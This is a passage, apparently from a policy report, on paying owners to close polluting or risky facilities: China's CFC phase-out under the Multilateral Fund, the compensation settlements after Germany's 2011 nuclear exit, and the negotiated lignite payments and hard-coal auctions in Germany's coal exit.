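China reported the end of its CFC production in 2007, apart from small exempted uses. By then the Fund had committed $150 million to closing the plants and about $54 million to moving the country's foam makers off CFC-11.

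In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. The best explanation was that somebody was emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year more than in the previous decade, although reported production was close to zero. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not account for a rise of that size.

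The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, whose supply was shrinking as the HCFC limits tightened. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from two islands downwind of China, one South Korean and one Japanese, and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

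The Chinese government inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened its controls. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply.

No evidence shows that the plants the Fund had paid to close started up again. The renewed production more likely came from small, hidden workshops supplying small foam makers, the part of the industry that the Fund had always found hardest to reach. Paying to close known plants does not remove the demand for CFC-11, which is not difficult to make.

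The Committee can withhold the next year's instalment if a country exceeds its ceiling, but it had already paid the last of the CFC money when the emissions rose. Its remaining influence came from the HCFC grants China was still receiving and from China's wish to be seen as a reliable member. A fund that spreads payments over ten years can check compliance only for those ten years, but the ban is meant to be permanent.

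Detection also depended on the two island stations happening to be in the right place. In July 2026 the Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional monitoring and $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The total is about a quarter of one percent of all the funding it has approved since 1991. Money may not be the main obstacle, since possible host countries worry about legal liability and control over their data. In November the parties failed to agree on terms for host countries and adopted no decision on monitoring.

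## Paying what courts require: Germany's nuclear exit

The Multilateral Fund mostly paid factories to switch to different chemicals. A nuclear plant cannot make a similar switch, so closing it early costs the owner its remaining profit. In 2000 Germany dealt with that loss by giving owners time, allowing each plant to produce a set quantity of electricity before it closed. In 2011 it cut that time short, and after ten years of litigation it agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion.

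### An allowance of electricity

German nuclear plants originally had no closing date. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens wanted to end nuclear power without paying compensation, and the power companies wanted to earn back their investments. On 14 June the two sides initialled an agreement that capped the electricity each plant could produce from the start of that year (Bundesregierung 2000). A plant that reached its cap lost the right to operate.

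The calculation assumed a working life of 32 years:

allowance = years left out of 32 × yearly output × 1.055

The yearly output was the average of the plant's five best years between 1990 and 1999, and the extra 5.5 percent mainly allowed for technical improvements. A plant with 17 years left and an average of 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year would get 17 × 10 × 1.055, or about 179 TWh. The formula was generous because a plant that produced less than in its best years could run for more than 32 years. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the allowances totaled 2,623 TWh, roughly 15 years of output for the whole industry.

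Companies could also move allowances between plants, normally from older to newer and from smaller to larger ones. A company could therefore close an unprofitable plant early and run a better one for longer, which made the exit cheaper for the owners without raising the total allowance. RWE, one of the largest producers, received an allowance of 107 TWh for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that was not running. In return, it dropped a lawsuit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its licence application.

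The government promised not to disturb the plants as long as they met the safety rules, and not to single out nuclear power through taxes or other measures. Both sides assumed that nobody would be entitled to compensation. The Greens quarrelled over the deal, but Blätter's *Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesregierung und den Energieversorgungsunternehmen* records that 64.4 percent of their party conference backed the government's course. Parliament made the agreement law in 2002.

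An allowance of this kind reduces the owner's loss instead of paying for it. The government spent nothing from its budget and did not have to value the plants, but the public had to live with the risk of an accident for longer and store more nuclear waste. Another drawback was that the law set no final date. A plant that stood idle kept its allowance, so a company that hoped for a friendlier government had no reason to use its allowance quickly.

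### The extension of 2010 and the reversal of 2011

A government friendlier to nuclear power took office after the 2009 election. On 28 October 2010 parliament voted to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years, as a bridge to renewable energy. The law added 1,804 TWh to the allowances, nearly twice what remained of the original ones. DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* reports that the last plant could have run until 2036.

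On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered operators to stop Germany's oldest reactors. A new law that took effect on 6 August closed eight of the 17 reactors for good, cancelled the whole extension and gave the other nine fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. The companies put their total losses at about €19 billion.

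The 2002 allowances remained valid, but some owners no longer had enough time to use them. The Swedish company Vattenfall owned half of Krümmel, a reactor that had 88 TWh of its allowance left but had to close after 27 years instead of 32. Vattenfall had almost no other German reactor to move its share to. RWE still had most of the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance but not enough running time at its other reactors to use it, while its competitors E.ON and EnBW had more running time than they needed.

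### What the Constitutional Court required

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall took the 2011 law to the Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in December 2016. Germany's constitution requires the state to pay for an expropriation, but the judges held that an expropriation happens only when the state or somebody else acquires the property. Nobody had acquired the reactors. The law therefore only limited how owners could use them, and a limit requires payment only if it would otherwise be disproportionate. (US law has its own test for this, the doctrine of regulatory taking.)

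The companies objected that Germany had learned nothing new about its own reactors between the extension and the reversal. The judges agreed that it had not, but still upheld the exit. In their view, it was a political decision whether to tolerate a technology with a tiny chance of an enormous accident, and parliament could respond when an accident abroad changed how much risk the public would accept.

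That left the question of what the owners had lost and whether each loss called for redress.

| Loss | Redress required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2010 extension | No | Parliament granted it for policy reasons, and the owners had given up nothing for it |
| 2002 allowances that a company could not use in its own plants | Yes | They were compensation for the original exit, and parliament had meant owners to rely on them |
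| Investments made because of the extension, from 28 October 2010 to 16 March 2011 | Yes | Parliament had encouraged the owners to make them |

The owners received no compensation for their largest loss, the 1,804 TWh, because they had been given this allowance for free and had held it for only a few months. The 2002 allowances had much stronger protection because the owners had received them in exchange for giving up the right to run their plants without limit. The judges said that a change of political opinion alone did not justify taking away such a transitional arrangement.

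Vattenfall could not use about 46 TWh, or 30 percent of its original allowance. RWE could not use 36 to 42 TWh, which was only 5 or 6 percent of its original allowance but equalled about four years of a reactor's output. Selling the surplus was not a reasonable option, because E.ON and EnBW were the only possible buyers and could largely dictate the price. The judges also rejected the argument that Vattenfall was to blame because Krümmel had stood idle for long periods. Under the 2002 law, its owners had been free to take their time.

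Letting the two companies use their allowances would have placed little burden on the public. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the stranded electricity equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with 262 years for the original allowances. Parliament could have avoided the problem by closing the reactors in a different order, without moving the final date. Most of what Germany later paid resulted from the badly arranged timetable.

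The judges gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to repair the law. Parliament could let some reactors run longer, guarantee the companies a sale on reasonable terms, or pay them. The payment had to be adequate but did not have to equal the full value of the electricity.

### Why the repair of 2018 failed

Parliament chose to pay compensation. The 2018 law would have set the sums only in 2023, when it would be clear how much electricity had gone unused. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* puts the expected cost at up to €1 billion.

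Vattenfall complained again, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) found that the law had never taken effect. The law was to take effect once the European Commission approved the payments under its state aid rules or issued a binding statement that they needed no approval. The government never formally notified the Commission. It received a letter from the Commission's competition department, and the environment ministry announced that the condition had been met, but such letters are informal and expressly non-binding.

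The law would have failed even with the right letter. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in its press release *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that owners would receive money only if they had first tried to sell their surplus on adequate terms. The law did not tell them which terms were adequate, so they had to accept a poor offer or risk getting nothing.

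The law also limited payment to half of the unused electricity at Krümmel and two thirds at Brunsbüttel, another closed reactor, matching Vattenfall's stakes. But E.ON owned the rest of both operating companies and might have been entitled to some of the money. If the unused electricity at Krümmel was worth 100 and all of it came from Vattenfall's share, the state would have paid 50 and Vattenfall might have kept only 25.

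Both faults were easy to foresee. *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (2020), a German legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, describes the defeat as avoidable and predictable, and cites heavy criticism of the law at its committee hearing.

### Vattenfall's claim under an investment treaty

Unlike its German competitors, Vattenfall could also seek compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. The treaty lets investors from one member country bring a claim against another member country before a panel of arbitrators. This investor-state arbitration gives foreign owners an entitlement in addition to any they have under national law. Because the arbitrators apply the treaty, a government can win in its own constitutional court and still have to pay.

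The World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, registered Vattenfall's claim against Germany on 31 May 2012. Vattenfall alleged indirect expropriation and unfair treatment, among other things. At the time, IISD's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out Put to the Test in International Investment Arbitration* reported that the claim could exceed €700 million. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the sum as €4.7 billion in its case record, *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*.

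*Vattenfall Dispute Settled* (Shiralkar, 2021) describes how Germany tried to stop the case early by objecting that the treaty did not cover claims between EU members and by repeatedly challenging the arbitrators. Neither ended the case, but the arbitrators never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. They closed the proceedings in November 2021, after the settlement, with ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021).

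This entitlement has since weakened within the EU. Law360's *Investors’ $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024) reports that two coal investors dropped a €1.4 billion case against the Netherlands after Germany's highest court declared it impermissible under EU law. Investors from outside the EU can still bring claims. UNCTAD's *Germany* lists one that the Swiss utility Azienda Elettrica Ticinese brought in 2023 over its stake in a German coal plant.

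### The settlement of 2021

On 5 March 2021, the government announced a settlement with all four companies. The draft law that followed, the Bundesregierung's *Referentenentwurf für ein Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), lists the payments.

| Company | Unused electricity (€ million) | Devalued investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
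| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The refund of a nuclear fuel tax to the companies is a separate matter. It arose because the Constitutional Court declared the tax void in 2017, as *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (Energy and Climate Law, 2017) describes.

The compensation was €33.22 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of unused electricity allowance. Vattenfall explained the method in its comments on the draft law, *Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021). The negotiators estimated what E.ON could earn between 2019 and 2022 by using its own share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel allowances in reactors that were still running, then subtracted costs taken from audited accounts. Vattenfall and RWE would get the same profit per MWh as E.ON,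 which had been able to use its allowance. An independent accounting firm checked the result for the government.

Vattenfall's half of the Krümmel allowance came to 44.1 TWh. Vattenfall could still use 3.1 TWh through its 20 percent stake in another reactor, which left 41.0 TWh. E.ON agreed to buy 13 TWh of this at €13.92 per MWh, and the state added €19.30 to bring the price to €33.22. The state paid the full price for the remaining 28 TWh. E.ON's purchase saved taxpayers about €181 million.

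In return for the money, the companies agreed to end every case about the 2011 exit and its aftermath, in Germany and abroad, and to bring no new ones except to enforce the deal. E.ON could use its own share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel allowances for free, and it got back what it had already paid Vattenfall for them. The government could reclaim the money if the European Commission or an EU court found it to be illegal state aid.

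### Whether the price was too high

The government defended the settlement by saying the companies had wanted much more. In Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*, state secretary Jochen Flasbarth called the price significantly lower than both what the companies had expected and the sum at stake in the arbitration. Environment minister Svenja Schulze made the same point in Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. Vattenfall called the settlement conservative but acceptable. BUND, the German branch of Friends of the Earth, welcomed the agreement but thought the compensation was much too high.

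Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, also thought Vattenfall had received far too much. He argued that investors usually inflate their arbitration claims wildly and that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. This is a good answer to the government's defence. Vattenfall received 30 percent of what it had claimed, but a claimant chooses the size of its own claim, so the discount is weak evidence that the final price was fair.

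The prices the companies had sought in trades with each other are more informative. E.ON had sued to get Krümmel electricity for nothing, or failing that for €8.16 per MWh. In 2019 it had agreed to pay Vattenfall €27.83. At that price the settlement would have cost the state about €400 million less. But Vattenfall had accepted that price when E.ON was practically the only buyer and the 2018 law was pressing owners to sell, conditions the Constitutional Court had objected to. A price well below €33.22 would probably have led to another lawsuit, although the 2016 judgment did not require full value and the government might have won.

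The two sides also disagreed about whether the payments covered interest. The draft law states that they do. Vattenfall replied that the calculation included no interest for the years since 2011, and that it had accepted this only as part of the whole package. Including interest would have raised the payments considerably. However, the price was calculated from electricity sold between 2019 and 2022, so it is not obvious that interest should run from 2011.

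### An end to lawsuits

None of this money bought consent to the closures. Krümmel and Brunsbüttel had been shut for almost ten years, and the government said the settlement did not affect the nuclear exit. Vattenfall wrote that it had never questioned the decision to end nuclear power. The settlement is the q = 1 case of the bargaining formula from the first section, in which the price depends on the expected award and not on the owner's full loss, so the companies could put their losses at €19 billion and settle for an eighth of that.

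The size of the award remained uncertain, and the arbitration probably raised it. Suppose, for illustration, that Vattenfall expected €1.1 billion under German law and saw a one in ten chance that the arbitrators would grant the full €4.7 billion instead. Its expected award would be €1.46 billion, slightly more than it accepted. A small chance of a very large award can therefore add hundreds of millions of euros to a settlement.

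The government had its own reasons to settle. By 2021 the exit had led to several cases in German courts, the arbitration and a complaint to the European Commission, and in some of these disputes the companies were suing each other. The judges had rejected the 2018 law without explaining how to divide the money between Vattenfall and E.ON, and the government expected the companies to challenge any new law they had not agreed to. A contract avoided such a challenge. According to an estimate in the draft law, negotiating the contract would take three meetings of about five hours each and cost both sides together less than €74,000.

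### What the reversals did to the value of a promise

The agreement of 2000 was meant to last, and both sides had promised to do their part, but it survived for ten years. The public was the first to lose by its collapse. It had accepted 15 more years of nuclear power in return for an end to it, and in 2010 the government postponed that end by an average of 12 years. The companies had no reason to complain until 2011, when the government took back the extension and part of the original allowance.

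The German case is a partial exception to Acemoglu's argument that nobody can enforce a state's promises. The Constitutional Court could not make the government keep the reactors open, but it did make the government pay for breaking its 2002 promise. The owners had a stronger claim because they had given something up in return for that promise and because parliament had written it into law. Parliament also approved the 2010 extension, but the owners could recover only what they had spent in reliance on it.

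Even a promise that courts will enforce loses value if enforcement takes ten years. At an interest rate of 4 percent, €100 paid ten years late without interest is worth about €68. A company that expected such a delay would want a promise of €148 to make up for a loss of €100. It would also have good reason to ask for cash at the outset instead of more time to operate, because a later government can shorten that time more easily than it can take back money already paid.

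## Negotiated sums and auctions: Germany's coal exit

Germany planned its coal exit while power companies were still suing over the nuclear one, and this time it tried to settle the payments before closing the plants. In 2018 the government appointed a Coal Commission with 31 members from industry, trade unions, environmental groups, research and the coal regions. Its decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so each large group could block them. In January 2019 the commission proposed ending coal power by 2038 at the latest and compensating the plant owners. As Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues explain in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (2022), the commission wanted to avoid lawsuits like those that followed the nuclear exit.

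Germany's 2020 coal exit law set compensation in two ways. For plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal used close to the mine, the government negotiated with two owners. It agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, which operates in eastern Germany. For plants that burn hard coal, which Germany imports, it held reverse auctions, in which owners bid the payment they wanted to stop burning coal and the best-value offers won.

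The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) gives two reasons for not using auctions to close lignite plants larger than 150 megawatts (MW). RWE and LEAG owned 90 percent of the lignite capacity, too much for real competition. Each plant also depends on a nearby mine that takes many years to replan, so an auction with an unpredictable winner could have left a mine without a customer. Smaller lignite plants had more varied owners and could join the auctions.

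Germany put the average lignite payment at €483,000 per MW, while the first auction paid hard-coal owners about €66,000. Some difference was to be expected, because lignite is cheaper to burn than imported coal and RWE also had to redesign its mines.

### How Germany arrived at the lignite sums

According to FÖS (2020), a German think tank on green taxes and budgets, the draft law would have based the payments on each plant's closing date, capacity and lost revenue. This approach was modelled on the formula for an earlier standby reserve, which paid owners to keep old lignite plants available before closing them. The final law gave only the two totals. According to a cabinet paper by the German government (2020), the money was only for closures up to 2030.

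Germany had to justify the payments to the European Commission because they might count as illegal state aid. The Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021) describes the model Germany submitted. The model simulated hourly electricity prices up to 2040, calculated when each plant would have run without the law, and added up the forgone profit. It then discounted the profits and the payments by 7.5 percent a year, because money in the distant future is worth less and is less certain.

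| Value in Germany's first calculation | RWE (€ million) | LEAG (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, undiscounted | 2,600 | 1,750 |
| Payment, discounted | 1,337 | 565 |
| Forgone profit, all plants, discounted | 1,525 | 1,291 |
| Forgone profit, only plants closing by 2030, discounted | 640 | 370 |

Each company received less than its total forgone profit. But if the money was for closures up to 2030, the last row is the right comparison, and it shows that RWE received about twice its loss and LEAG about one and a half times its loss.

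Germany also pointed to the cost of restoring the mines. When a plant closes early, its mine is left with a different shape than planned and less earth to stabilise the slopes. Consultants put RWE's additional costs at €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion, mostly for replanning the Hambach mine to spare a nearby forest. They put the additional costs for LEAG's mines in Lusatia at only €14 million to €35 million. LEAG claimed damages of about €2 billion, including personnel costs and lost briquette sales.

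The government's bargaining position is harder to judge. The Coal Commission had recommended closing the plants by regulation if there was no deal by 30 June 2020. Westphal notes in an expert statement to parliament that an early version of the law allowed this, but that the provision was removed shortly before the law passed. A draft contract existed by then, so the removal cannot explain the price. But it left parliament without a ready alternative when voting on the contract in January 2021.

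In return for the money, RWE and LEAG accepted fixed closing dates and gave up their right to sue. Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* argues that the promise not to sue was very valuable to the state after the nuclear judgment, and that the payment was largely a legal settlement. But the law firm GGSC warned in *Braunkohleausstiegsvertrag und Demokratieprinzip* that breaking the contract might cost a later parliament more in damages than changing an ordinary law would.

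The value of the promise depends on what a court would have awarded. RWE said the constitution protected its plants, mines and permits. The European Commission thought RWE's claim was weak, because German law does not guarantee owners enough time to recover an investment, let alone future profits. According to RWE's accounts, 14 of its 16 units would have been fully written off by their original closing dates. The other two would still have had a book value of about €570 million in March 2030, a little over a fifth of the payment. The scheme therefore paid for the old plants, whose owners were least likely to win in court.

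### What the European Commission doubted

EU rules limit state aid to the minimum needed. In March 2021 the European Commission opened an investigation because it doubted that the payments met this test.

Its main objection was that Germany had counted profits far into the future. In its model, Germany assumed RWE's plants would otherwise have run for 48 to 70 years, the last until 2061. RWE's forgone profit exceeded its payment only if Germany counted profits up to 2051. For one unit, Niederaußem D, the model included 14 years of lost profit, although Germany could not confirm that the unit would meet the pollution limits due in August 2021.

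The price forecasts, made in 2018, were also out of date. The forecast cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide was $25 in 2025 and $43 in 2040. European power plants need a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit, and allowances averaged €81 in 2022. Higher carbon prices hurt lignite more than other fuels because a typical lignite plant emits about a tonne per megawatt-hour (MWh). The European Commission had detailed figures for only two units and no test of how different prices would change the result.

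For LEAG, the calculation depended on two mine extensions that did not yet have permits. Without the extensions, the company's forgone profit fell to €371 million, below the discounted payment of €565 million. The restoration costs were also uncertain because the consultants had relied on public information and on closing dates that differed from those in the law.

### A new calculation for RWE

In October 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government and RWE changed their deal. RWE agreed to close its three newest large units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. Two older units, due to close at the end of 2022, could run for another 15 months while electricity was expensive. The total payment stayed at €2.6 billion.

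Germany said the extra income from the two old units helped offset the loss of almost nine years' operation at the three new ones. This casts doubt on the first model, in which RWE's units closing after 2030 accounted for 58 percent of the forgone profit. If those later years had been so valuable, RWE would probably have asked for more. However, it did get its money sooner, in ten instalments instead of 15. At a 7.5 percent discount rate, the new schedule is worth about 11 percent more than the old one, assuming both had started on time.

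Germany then replaced its calculation with one that covered nine old units closing by March 2025 and counted their profits only until the end of 2026. The new calculation used market prices for future delivery of electricity and carbon allowances, and it included the fixed costs of mining, which the first model had left out. The eight profitable units would have made a combined profit of €2.2 billion, compared with a discounted payment of €1.7 billion. The European Commission rejected the profits claimed for 2026, which reduced the total to €2.0 billion, still more than the payment. It approved the payment on 11 December 2023.

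The new method was much easier to check, because power companies routinely sell their output up to three years ahead and RWE could have locked in those profits at the quoted prices. The units closing after 2026 and the mine restoration costs were no longer needed to justify the sum, so the European Commission never decided what they were worth.

But the sum had not changed since 2020, and it passed because of the energy crisis. The average German wholesale price rose from €30.5 per MWh in 2020 to €96.8 in 2021 and €235.4 in 2022. After paying for its allowances, a plant emitting one tonne per MWh would have had about €5 per MWh left in 2020, less than the cost of mining the lignite. In 2022 it would have had more than €150. The approval shows that RWE gave up valuable production, but not that the government struck a good bargain given what it knew in 2020.

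The result also depends on discounting. Without discounting, the payment of €2.6 billion is larger than the forgone profit of €2.3 billion. The payment is smaller after discounting only because most of it arrives later than the profits would have.

A more basic limit is that this kind of test compares the payment with the owner's full loss, although an owner who might otherwise be forced to close will accept less. Suppose RWE's loss was €2.2 billion, the chance of compulsory closure was 50 percent, and a court would have awarded €0.5 billion after such a closure. By the formula in the first section, RWE's acceptance price would have been €1.35 billion. A payment of €1.7 billion would pass the European Commission's test and still be €350 million more than the government needed to offer.

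### A fixed and a conditional payment for LEAG

The same approach would not work for LEAG, whose plants close between 2028 and 2038. Market prices for the 2030s are not yet known, and EU guidelines require governments to update a calculation if the closure comes more than three years after the award. Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) reports that the European Commission insisted on payment in stages to avoid overcompensation. The two sides reached an understanding in June 2024, the Bundestag approved the amended contract on 6 November 2025, and the Commission gave its approval on 18 November.

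The €1.75 billion became a maximum. Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* (2025) puts the fixed part at about €1.2 billion, with up to €550 million more if LEAG's plants would have been profitable after their closing dates. The fixed part covers additional costs of early closure. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, these include restoring the mines, lost interest on the savings set aside for that work, and payments to employees whose pension or next job pays less than their old one.

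The amended contract, the Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), contains the formula for the conditional part. Each year after a unit closes, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy markets, estimates what the unit would have earned. It subtracts the cost of allowances and fuel, and the fixed costs the owner saves by closing, from the price of electricity for delivery that year. It then multiplies the result by the unit's capacity and the number of hours in which the unit would have made money.

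The example below uses the contract's cost figures for an older unit. It leaves out inflation and smaller items such as heat sales, and assumes the plant turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity.

| € per MWh | Allowance costs €55 | Allowance costs €75 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Carbon allowance, one tonne | −55.0 | −75.0 |
| Lignite | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Fixed costs of the plant | −19.5 | −19.5 |
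| Fixed costs of the mine | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| Forgone profit | 9.3 | −10.7 |

A 500 MW unit that would have run for 5,000 hours forgoes about €23 million in profit in the first case and none in the second. In practice, higher allowance prices also raise the price of electricity, but usually by less than they raise a lignite plant's costs.

LEAG can receive these payments for up to five years per unit, but they stop if the result is zero or negative two years in a row. This solves much of the forecasting problem. If carbon prices make lignite unprofitable, the government saves up to €550 million, and if lignite stays profitable, LEAG receives some of what it lost. The calculation still relies on the agency's estimate of how many hours a closed plant would have run.

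The new terms may also influence when LEAG closes its plants. In November 2020, Germany told the European Commission that closing a plant early would not reduce the payment, so owners had no reason to keep plants open to collect it. Under the amended contract, LEAG loses the conditional payment for a unit it chooses to close early, but keeps it if the government brings the date forward in an official review. The effect may be small, because LEAG can claim little forgone profit for a unit that is losing money.

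The contract also required LEAG's owners, including parent companies and individual shareholders named by the government, to give up legal action. The parties excluded investment arbitration, which Vattenfall had used in the nuclear dispute.

### How the hard-coal auctions worked

The law set a maximum for the hard-coal capacity left on the market, falling from 15,000 MW in 2022 to 8,000 MW in 2030 and zero by 2038. The first two auction rounds had fixed sizes. For later rounds, the Federal Network Agency calculated how much capacity had to close to meet that path and invited owners to bid to close their plants. Plants in southern Germany could not take part in the first round because the grid there depended on them. They could join later rounds, but their bids were penalized in the ranking if the grid needed them.

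Each owner submitted a sealed bid in euros per MW, below a ceiling that fell over time. The agency divided the bid by the plant's average yearly emissions per MW over the previous three years and accepted the bids with the lowest cost per tonne. Winners received what they had bid and had to stop burning coal, but they could convert the plant to gas or biomass. *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) describes a US auction that similarly ranked fishing boats by their past revenue divided by the owner's bid.

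Suppose the agency wants to close 1,000 MW and receives three bids for plants of 500 MW each.

| Plant | Bid (€ per MW) | Yearly emissions (tonnes per MW) | Bid per tonne (€) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and power plant | 90,000 | 3,600 | 25 | Accepted |
| Modern plant | 120,000 | 4,000 | 30 | Accepted |
| Old plant, seldom used | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | Rejected |

The two winners, which had been emitting 3.8 million tonnes a year, receive €105 million in total. If the agency had taken the lowest bids per MW, it would have closed the old plant and the heat and power plant for €70 million, but together those emitted only 2.3 million tonnes a year. Ranking by emissions costs €35 million more and removes another 1.5 million tonnes a year.

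A weakness of the ranking is that it uses past yearly emissions and leaves out how long a plant would have kept running. A plant due to close in two years can rank as highly as one with 20 years left. The ranking also leaves out emissions from the plants that replace the closed plant's electricity.

Owners can also bid more than they need. If the owner of the heat and power plant in the example guessed the other bids, it could ask for the first-round ceiling of €165,000 per MW. That comes to about €46 per tonne, still less than the old plant's €50, so the owner would win and collect €37.5 million more. Sealed bids make such guesses risky, provided enough plants compete.

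To discourage owners from holding out for a better price, the government lowered the price ceiling from €165,000 per MW to €89,000 over seven rounds. From the fifth round, it could also close the oldest remaining plants without compensating their owners if too few owners bid. Heavy investment in modernisation could take up to three years off a plant's official age, which moved it down the list for closure.

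| Round | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity accepted (MW, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 165,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| 2 (2021) | 155,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 (2021) | 155,000 | 2,480 | 2,100 |
| 4 (2021) | 116,000 | 433 | 500 |
| 5 (2022) | 107,000 | 1,222 | 1,000 |

The ceilings for the sixth and seventh rounds were €98,000 and €89,000. The agency could not accept part of a plant, so it sometimes bought more than it had asked for.

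Competition was strong in the first round. According to the agency's results, winners received an average of about €66,000 per MW, which was 40 percent of the ceiling, and €317 million in total. In the third round, the agency accepted every valid bid and still fell short of its capacity target, and the average rose to about €103,000 per MW. Owners who expect too few bids to meet the target have little reason to bid below the ceiling. The threat of closure without compensation, which matters most when bids are few, did not yet apply.

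### Whether Germany paid too much

The strongest reason to think Germany overpaid is that carbon prices might have closed many of the plants anyway. An allowance cost about €15 when the Coal Commission first met in 2018, €30 at the first auction, €50 at the third and more than €80 by early 2022. Government-subsidised renewable power also reduced the hours in which coal plants could earn money.

As hard coal plants lost value, bids should have fallen, because an owner expecting losses would gain from closing even for a small payment. But if the owner can win with a high bid, the state pays for a closure that would have happened anyway. Clean Energy Wire's *European Commission greenlights German hard coal exit tenders* reports that environmental groups criticised payments for shutting unprofitable plants. Scott and colleagues judge the auctions effective but not necessarily cost-effective,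 and warn that the prospect of payment may have kept some loss-making plants open. The early rounds also paid for plants less than ten years old, since modern plants ran longer hours and ranked well on emissions. Closing them probably avoided more years of operation than closing the oldest plants would have.

Critics made their own estimates for lignite. A second paper by FÖS (2020) cites calculations by the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, that put adequate compensation for the two companies at €2.34 billion to €3.34 billion, compared with the €4.35 billion in the law. LEAG's share of the estimate was about €0.77 billion, less than half the sum it was granted in the law. That leaves €1.57 billion to €2.57 billion for RWE, depending on the cost of redesigning its mines, so RWE's €2.6 billion was about right at the upper end of the range.

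LEAG's critics also pointed out that Vattenfall, which owned the plants until 2016, had planned to close some of them at about the same time as the law later required. The government replied that LEAG had adopted a new plan in 2017 to operate its mines for longer, and that companies often change such plans. It also noted that the standby reserve had cost €600,000 per MW, more than the €483,000 for the lignite exit. That comparison is weak, because owners of plants in the reserve had to keep them ready to run.

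The government's better defence was that it knew when the plants would close and could be fairly confident that the owners would not challenge the law. It had considered a minimum carbon price, but thought that setting it too low would delay the closures and setting it too high might shut many plants at once. This certainty was a real benefit, but it would have been worth less if the government had a strong legal position, as the European Commission thought it did.

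Critics who called lignite unprofitable in 2020 were using reasonable prices for that year, but because of the energy crisis, RWE's old units could have earned billions over the next three years. Prices could easily have moved the other way. LEAG's conditional payment handles this uncertainty better than a fixed sum. If Germany had used one for RWE too, it would have paid for actual market losses instead of forecast ones, though given how prices turned out, that might have cost it more.

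The EU limits total emissions by limiting the number of allowances. If Germany closes a coal plant and nobody cancels the allowances it would have used, other companies can buy them and emit more, which is a form of leakage. The law therefore provides for Germany to cancel allowances equal to the additional emissions saved, minus those that the EU's own reserve removes from the market. The climate benefit depends on both the closures and how accurately officials estimate how many allowances to cancel.

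### Payments to workers and regions

Workers, towns and local businesses also lost from the exit. RWE's power subsidiary had about 7,500 jobs in lignite, and whole towns depended on the mines for tax revenue and business. The payments to owners did little for mine suppliers or local shops, so the government paid for these losses separately.

The law and a companion act on regional development provided about €40 billion for the coal regions until 2038, roughly nine times the payments to RWE and LEAG. The money supports railways, broadband, new research institutes and allowances for older workers who retire early. The Coal Commission had also recommended retraining and protection against dismissal. The regions and workers were included largely because representatives of the regions and trade unions sat on the commission and could block a plan that paid only the owners.

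Regional aid, unlike compensation for a measured loss, reaches people whom the government could not identify. A miner who retires early can receive a payment based on lost income, but nobody can say in advance which young people in Lusatia would have worked in a mine, or which businesses will fail without one. The risk is that much of the money goes to those who would have done well anyway. Regional investment also takes years to create jobs, and the new jobs may not suit former miners. The unions remained concerned that the plan did not explain how the regions would make the change.

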